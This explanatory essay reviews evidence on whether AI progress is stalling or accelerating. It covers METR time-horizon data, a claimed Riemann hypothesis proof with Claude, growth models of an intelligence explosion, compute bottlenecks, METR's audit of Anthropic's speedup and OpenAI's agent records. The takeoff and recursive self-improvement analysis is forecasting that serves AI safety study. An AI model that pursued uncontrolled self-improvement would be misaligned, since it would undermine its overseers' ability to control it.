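By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. It had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be real or a statistical artefact.

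In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. They found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. At the start of 2026, observers had estimated growth of about tenfold a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The update therefore gives no sign of a stall on tasks with clear answers.

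Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, but the designs have improved. METR rates those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. People have to score the work, they may disagree, and it can take months to find out whether a research idea is good. Slow feedback also hampers reinforcement learning, so progress on these tasks could stall while the main chart keeps rising.

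METR's separate study of the speedup at Anthropic also relied on well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On the day METR published its update, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

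ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the function's zeros have a real part of ½, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers. If this is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the two divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, so he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in the parts it supplied.

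He published the proof only as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. A machine-generated version in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. Lean can confirm that the code proves the theorem stated in it, but people must still check that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code contains no hidden assumptions.

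The early checks were favourable. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified the code on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" that it was correct, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Formal acceptance will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement.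 Alpöge did not state which version of Claude he used, so outsiders cannot tell whether customers have access to the same ability.

If the proof holds, it is strong evidence against the idea that models can only recombine what people already know. It is weaker evidence about what models can do in work generally, because an expert had chosen the approach and because mathematics in Lean gives a model instant, exact feedback on every step, which hardly any other work does.

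### Why a capped score must flatten

Errors in a benchmark can make progress appear to have stopped. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. At least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.

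A benchmark without errors also stops showing progress once models can answer nearly everything. In the essay *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (December 2025) treats this flattening as a limit on scaling. Shukla plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute and fits an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95%. Ten times the compute adds about 12 percentage points near 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3 near 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. Shukla concludes that scale alone will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason, learn and adapt as people do.

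Benchmark scores would have to level off as they neared 100%, however fast capability grew. A model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 more points, so the next five tenfold increases in compute can add no more than 2 points each on average. Progress looks steadier when measured by errors, since going from 90% to 95% halves them, and so does going from 95% to 97.5%.

The position of the ceiling is also poorly supported. Shukla anchors the curve to two models, and many S-shaped curves with different ceilings pass through the same two points. The essay reports that other types of curve gave similar results at high compute, but they too assume that growth levels off. One anchor also appears to be wrong. Shukla gives Llama 3 70B about 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives

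6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Shukla estimates that the other anchor, Claude 4.1, is at about 10²⁵. The two models would then differ by less than a factor of two rather than a factor of ten, and that gap is too small to show the shape of a curve that spans many orders of magnitude.

Shukla treats a score of 90% on a multiple-choice exam as a stand-in for AGI. By that standard, Claude 4.1 had roughly reached AGI in 2025, because the curve passes 90% at about the amount of compute the essay attributes to that model. The exam is evidently the wrong measure. The essay's more modest point, that larger models bring diminishing returns on tests of general knowledge, is sound. Shukla also expects further gains from longer reasoning and better post-training, which have since produced many of the gains.

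### Tasks that a program can check

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. The original tasks all had automatic scoring, and none involved other people or agents. Few had tight resource limits or severe penalties for a mistake. METR itself had listed these differences from real work. Witkin adds that the people who supplied the human completion times were a very small and biased sample, drawn from the researchers' own circles.

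In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care METR took over its tasks but calls human working time a flawed measure of difficulty. Tasks that take people a long time are not always hard for machines. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a calculator no noticeable time, while people instantly recognise a friend's face, which computers could not do for decades. A time horizon of 12 hours on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any 12-hour job.

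These objections bear more on what the trend means than on whether it has stopped. Naam considers extrapolations from METR's chart badly misleading but still describes the abilities documented in company records as impressive, and OpenAI's own records show them improving.

### Capability has no good scale

Lewis raises a more basic problem. Measuring whether progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. AI has no such scale. By METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to time horizon, the 426-minute gain between these two versions was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

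The ECI shows close to linear gains over the same period. Lewis argues that the ECI and METR's time-horizon chart contain nearly the same information on different axes. In METR's data, a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of tasks it solves. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Steady improvement in a model would then produce exponentially longer time horizons, and the steep curve would reflect this growth in human task times as much as how fast AI is advancing.

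Lewis also doubts the acceleration that both measures show in 2024. METR's shortest tasks need a single step, while its longer ones need many, so small gains in accuracy have a larger effect on the longer tasks. As models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, their scores could have begun to rise faster even if the underlying rate of improvement had not changed. The ECI may have been distorted in a similar way. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards concentrated on mathematics, coding and reasoning, at which the new models were especially good, and these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The two measures might then agree because they share a distortion. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the acceleration could also be real.

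Lewis's argument weakens claims of a slowdown as much as claims of an acceleration, because both depend on the size of each step. A stall is easier to recognise because a model that beats another on many tests is probably more capable, even if nobody can tell by how much. If new models failed to beat old ones on unsaturated tests for years, that would be good evidence of a stall in the skills those tests cover, but the record since 2018 contains no such period. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad way to assess AI's wider effects, because people care about unemployment or what customers will pay whether or not anyone can define capability.

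## Economic models that allow both a stall and a takeoff

Benchmark trends show how fast AI has improved, but not what would happen once AI systems did most AI research. Economists study that question with growth models, which relate technological progress to the effort people put into it. The same equation can produce a stall, steady growth or a takeoff, depending mainly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and whether AI systems doing research can make progress without more chips.

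### A growth model with several outcomes

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work it gets out of a fixed set of chips. Its growth rate is

growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

R is research effort by people or AI. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. If β is 1, doubling S halves the growth that the same effort produces.

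Suppose first that people do all the research and their effort stays constant. With β = 1, if the first doubling of S takes six months, the next takes one year, then two, four and eight years. Software progress would practically stall within a few doublings, although the equation sets no limit on how good software can get. Developers have avoided this so far by increasing research effort every year.

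If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S also doubles R, because the same chips can do twice as much research. The growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises with each doubling if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The returns parameter r = λ/β summarises this. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The table assumes that β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

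| r | Change in growth rate with each doubling of S | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −19% | one-eighth of the original | 39 months | 15 years |
| 1 | none | unchanged | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 | +23% | eight times the original | 4 weeks | 2.3 years |

In practice, an r of 1.3 would probably come from a β below 1 rather than a λ above 1. That would change the speeds in the table but not their direction.

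With r at 1.3, the formula predicts that software will become infinitely good after 32 months. Physical limits would prevent this, so r must eventually fall below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, see no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above the capability of the first AI systems that can automate AI research.

Progress can also start very fast when r is below 1. In one of their examples, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. The first year brings about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, the second about one and a half, and the third about one. A burst of progress after automation would therefore not prove that a takeoff had begun.

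The formula treats improvement as continuous, but developers must train each new model before using it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that growth cannot run towards infinity unless the time each pass through the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation took three months to train, there could be only four a year, however many AI researchers worked on them. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model.

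### How quickly ideas get harder to find

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. Bloom's team found in 2020 that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s.

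Ideas can get harder to find even when r is well above 1. Over four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times, or about every two years, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which makes r about five. Chip progress did not take off, because people still had to do the research, and their number grew only as fast as companies hired them.

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. If S grows at a constant rate, R^λ must be rising as fast as S^β, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1.

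Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, collected estimates of r. For computer vision, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The others were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures leave out some sources of progress, such as improvements after pretraining and entirely new abilities. Allowing for those, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4.

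Their estimates use the number of researchers as a proxy for all research effort. But the supply of chips was also growing in those years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their range to 0.5–2 for a world with fixed hardware. This adjustment is based on judgement. The lower range includes both the slowing and the accelerating case in the table.

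Later estimates are no more decisive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a Forethought estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate for language models is higher, at 1.9 (range 1.1 to 3.2), but it also comes from a period of rapidly growing compute.

### When researchers need more chips

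An AI researcher with a promising idea usually has to test it by training a model. If AI supplies a million ideas but the laboratory has chips for only a thousand tests, most may go to waste. How serious this is depends on whether thinking and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, but if they are complements, extra researchers add little without more chips.

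Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, and set both to 1 at the start. Here is one simple formula for each case:

- Substitutes: research effort = (½√K + ½√L)²
- Complements: research effort = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

| Research labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Effort if substitutes | Effort if complements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 2.00 |

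In the complements case, effort can never exceed 2 without more compute. Once effort nears that limit, R stops growing, and with β = 1 each doubling of software again takes twice as long as the one before. AI progress could therefore stall even if AI automated all the thinking in AI research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations in total from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and they measured how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in compute per employee when the price of compute relative to wages changes by 1%. Compute and labor are substitutes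 if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Their first calculation used raw compute and gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. The second used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as compute got cheaper. The result was a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

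In Whitfill and Wu's model, a takeoff with fixed hardware is plausible in the substitutes case if r is above 1. In the complements case, it would require improvements to get easier to find as software got better, which they consider fairly implausible. Their two calculations therefore point to opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter less if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

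The choice between the two calculations depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This result is the best reason to think small experiments might be enough. But if the ratio stayed at a thousand to one, each small experiment would still need more compute as the largest models grew. Small experiments would remove the bottleneck only if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from them.

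### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

More efficient algorithms could also make a fixed stock of chips go further. By one well-known estimate, they reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this figure by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10, and they estimated from published research that others contributed another factor of less than 10. Small models had therefore gained less than 100-fold in total.

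Most of the missing improvement seems to appear only at larger scale. The team compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trends to the compute that developers used in 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann's team found.

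If the result holds, past progress in algorithms overstates what AI researchers could achieve with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. If T then rises to 20, capability jumps to 400, because algorithms good enough to use the extra compute already exist. A stall caused by a chip shortage could therefore end abruptly when more chips arrive.

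Gundlach's team used models with at most 29 million parameters, so its figure for 2023 depends on extending the curves very far. Its work also leaves part of the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained. Cunningham and colleagues also caution that developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. If compute stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed size, as university laboratories already do, but nobody knows how much they would find.

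### Partial automation

Laboratories won't switch from human to AI research overnight, so Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, separates growth in the share of research tasks AI can do from growth in the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to be fast enough for a takeoff. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more work.

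For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, just above the threshold. For the share of tasks, r is 3.45, well above it. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and 49% of them produced a takeoff. He warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of about ten.

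Tadepalli bases the share of tasks on METR's time horizons. He assumes that the lengths of AI research tasks follow the same pattern as those of METR's test tasks, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. This assumption is too optimistic if choosing research directions stays hard for AI however long its time horizon becomes. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so even the simulations that end in a takeoff don't rule out a stall caused by a shortage of chips.

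Partial automation could also produce a short burst of progress followed by a slowdown. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute needed for that process by a factor of 100, the total falls to 50.5% of the original amount. Efficiency nearly doubles, but even unlimited further progress on the same process would reduce the total only to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than at others.

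They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI improved little at work whose results are hard to check. People could reasonably describe the same years as a takeoff or a stall, depending on which tasks they looked at.

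### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each ECI point would have to increase research effort for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the result exceeds 1:

1. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
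2. The increase in research effort per ECI point is unknown.
3. Capability rises by about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of efficiency, or about 15 points for a tenfold gain.

The unknown quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per ECI point.

To estimate the actual figure, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Evidence from the time of the earlier model did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, the loop would be too weak to sustain itself, and the economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

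They also think the loop is getting stronger. The average since February 2025 includes months when AI contributed little, so the latest models may add more than 9% per point. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the return to research being 1. They also list a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, which includes all stages of development. If that estimate is right and research inputs grow at the same rate as before, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point. The loop would then already be strong enough if the fourfold gain were real, but not if the true gain were twofold, which is about 4% per point. However, research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal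 coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs grew faster without matching growth in efficiency, the return would be lower and the threshold higher.

In a September 2026 essay, Naam estimates a much larger gap: the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a gap that large would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. That is not far from the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey, although it was not limited to AI researchers.

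Naam thinks AI could one day do research without human help and still not take off, because each improvement would be harder to find than the last. He also doubts that AI will do research on its own soon. At OpenAI, models working without help completed 86% of research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, but research on a new model requires a long series of much harder tasks. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, so he isn't predicting a stall.

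Naam's estimate assumes that the loop's current strength is a good guide to its later strength. The best reply is that the loop may strengthen sharply as AI takes over the tasks that still require people. However much AI speeds up 90% of the work, the whole can become at most ten times as fast, but that limit rises to 100 times if AI speeds up 99%. A loop that is five times too weak now could therefore become strong enough after a fairly small increase in the share of work that AI can do, unless experiments and chips then became the limit. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same, and he calls for better data.

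## Measurements of AI-assisted research inside the laboratories

How close AI research is to accelerating itself depends on how much AI already helps researchers, and AI companies hold most of the evidence. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and OpenAI published records of what its agents do for its researchers. Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. But agents still fail at much everyday research work and do badly when they have to run a whole project.

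### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included around fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

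thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it saw (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on agents and the history of gains in efficiency. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out.

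The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only METR's chosen way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable analysis choices gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Considering all the evidence they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project estimated a doubling, and said they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

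Including unreleased models changes the result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speedup of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models are evidence against this explanation, but outsiders cannot test them.

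When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could hide part of a real acceleration. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, so some of the later speedup could be a recovery.

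All these figures apply only to well-specified tasks, because the index consists of benchmarks whose answers are easy to check. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. The doubling is also weak evidence of how fast models are improving at research judgement.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though it calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

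Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls on Slack, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had made similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noted that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

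Anthropic's code output is easier to count. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Under that assumption, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, researchers who produce twice as much may still have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

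Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes Anthropic's own index, which rates each area of AI research and development from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works fully autonomously. At level 4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude reached that level for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and reached level 5 in no area. METR's interviews similarly suggested that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. However, the index measures who does the work, and a company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without getting its next model much sooner.

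### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

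The redactions cover much of the information that would help readers judge the risk of a stall. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is probably the best-informed outside opinion, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR is not confident in this opinion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR also makes no claim about progress after those 12 months.

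There is still some reason to trust the main result. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and might have gained from looking fast, but its public statements had claimed less than METR found. In August it said in a public document that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version of the document was just below two, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

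The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from more capable models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against the policy. Anthropic is unlikely to disclose exactly what drives the speedup in that analysis, given his reasons for the redactions.

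### Records of agents' work at OpenAI

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

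Researchers also ran more experiments each, although OpenAI notes that its compute supply had grown a lot too. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team ended its office hours so it could work on other improvements. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents produced.

Most of these numbers measure activity, which can rise without a matching gain in results. To measure results, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

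In a further report on 18 November, OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded without help. On tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, where they watch for known signs of trouble, but only 25% of the time at inference code, the software that runs finished models.

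OpenAI cautioned that the mix of tasks researchers delegate may have changed over those months. Such a change could greatly distort the average success rate. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks. If researchers at first delegated only inference code and later made monitoring 39% of the total, average success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But in September OpenAI observed that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, and if those were harder than the earlier ones, the agents improved more than the average shows. Giving each new model the same set of tasks would show how much the agents had improved.

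### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

In his November essay, Naam used these records and similar ones from Google to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he calculates that the best models of 1 September should have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times as long as the horizon of about 12 minutes he derives from OpenAI's records, and 177 times as long as the 9 minutes or so he derives from Google's. A fairer comparison, between each company's records and the extrapolation for the same model, gives ratios of 33 and 41. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of a rapid takeoff, overestimates the horizon by a factor of more than 100 for both companies.

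An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is compatible with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If METR's formula fits OpenAI's tasks, these two results imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about 11 times the 80% horizon. METR found nearly the same ratio for Claude Opus 4.5, so Naam's choice of 80% probably doesn't explain why the companies' horizons look so short.

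Naam responds to the objection that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert into time horizons. The conversion is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to remove the whole gap, even when the same models are compared. He also responds to the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That might explain some of the 133-fold gap, which involves the best models anywhere, but it cannot explain why OpenAI's own models fall short of their benchmark scores. Naam has little Anthropic data to test this second objection, and he calls the company's secrecy irresponsible.

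The remaining objection is that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea was never going to work. Such tasks would considerably lower the measured 80% horizon. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, whatever their length, the same formula would give an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes on the possible ones instead of 12, and the ratio would fall from 33 to about 13. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap, but a lot of it would probably remain.

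Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is evidence that progress in real research was slower than forecasters expected, but not that it stalled, because the horizon still grew.

### Two research papers by agents

Companies' records mostly cover tasks that a researcher has already defined. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could take on a whole project by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers, having spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results.

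Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for chips, and web access. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors criticised the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

The logs show that the agents proposed directions close to the original authors' but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding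 caveats.

Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because ordinary peer review is unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the researchers who judged the papers in this study knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's software probably did not cause them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models, and the result may already be out of date for them.

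### How these findings can all be true

METR measured how fast models are improving, while Naam and Kirgis's team looked at how good they are at particular kinds of work. A model can improve quickly and still be poor at research. It can also speed up research greatly without being able to do it alone, as long as people choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed.

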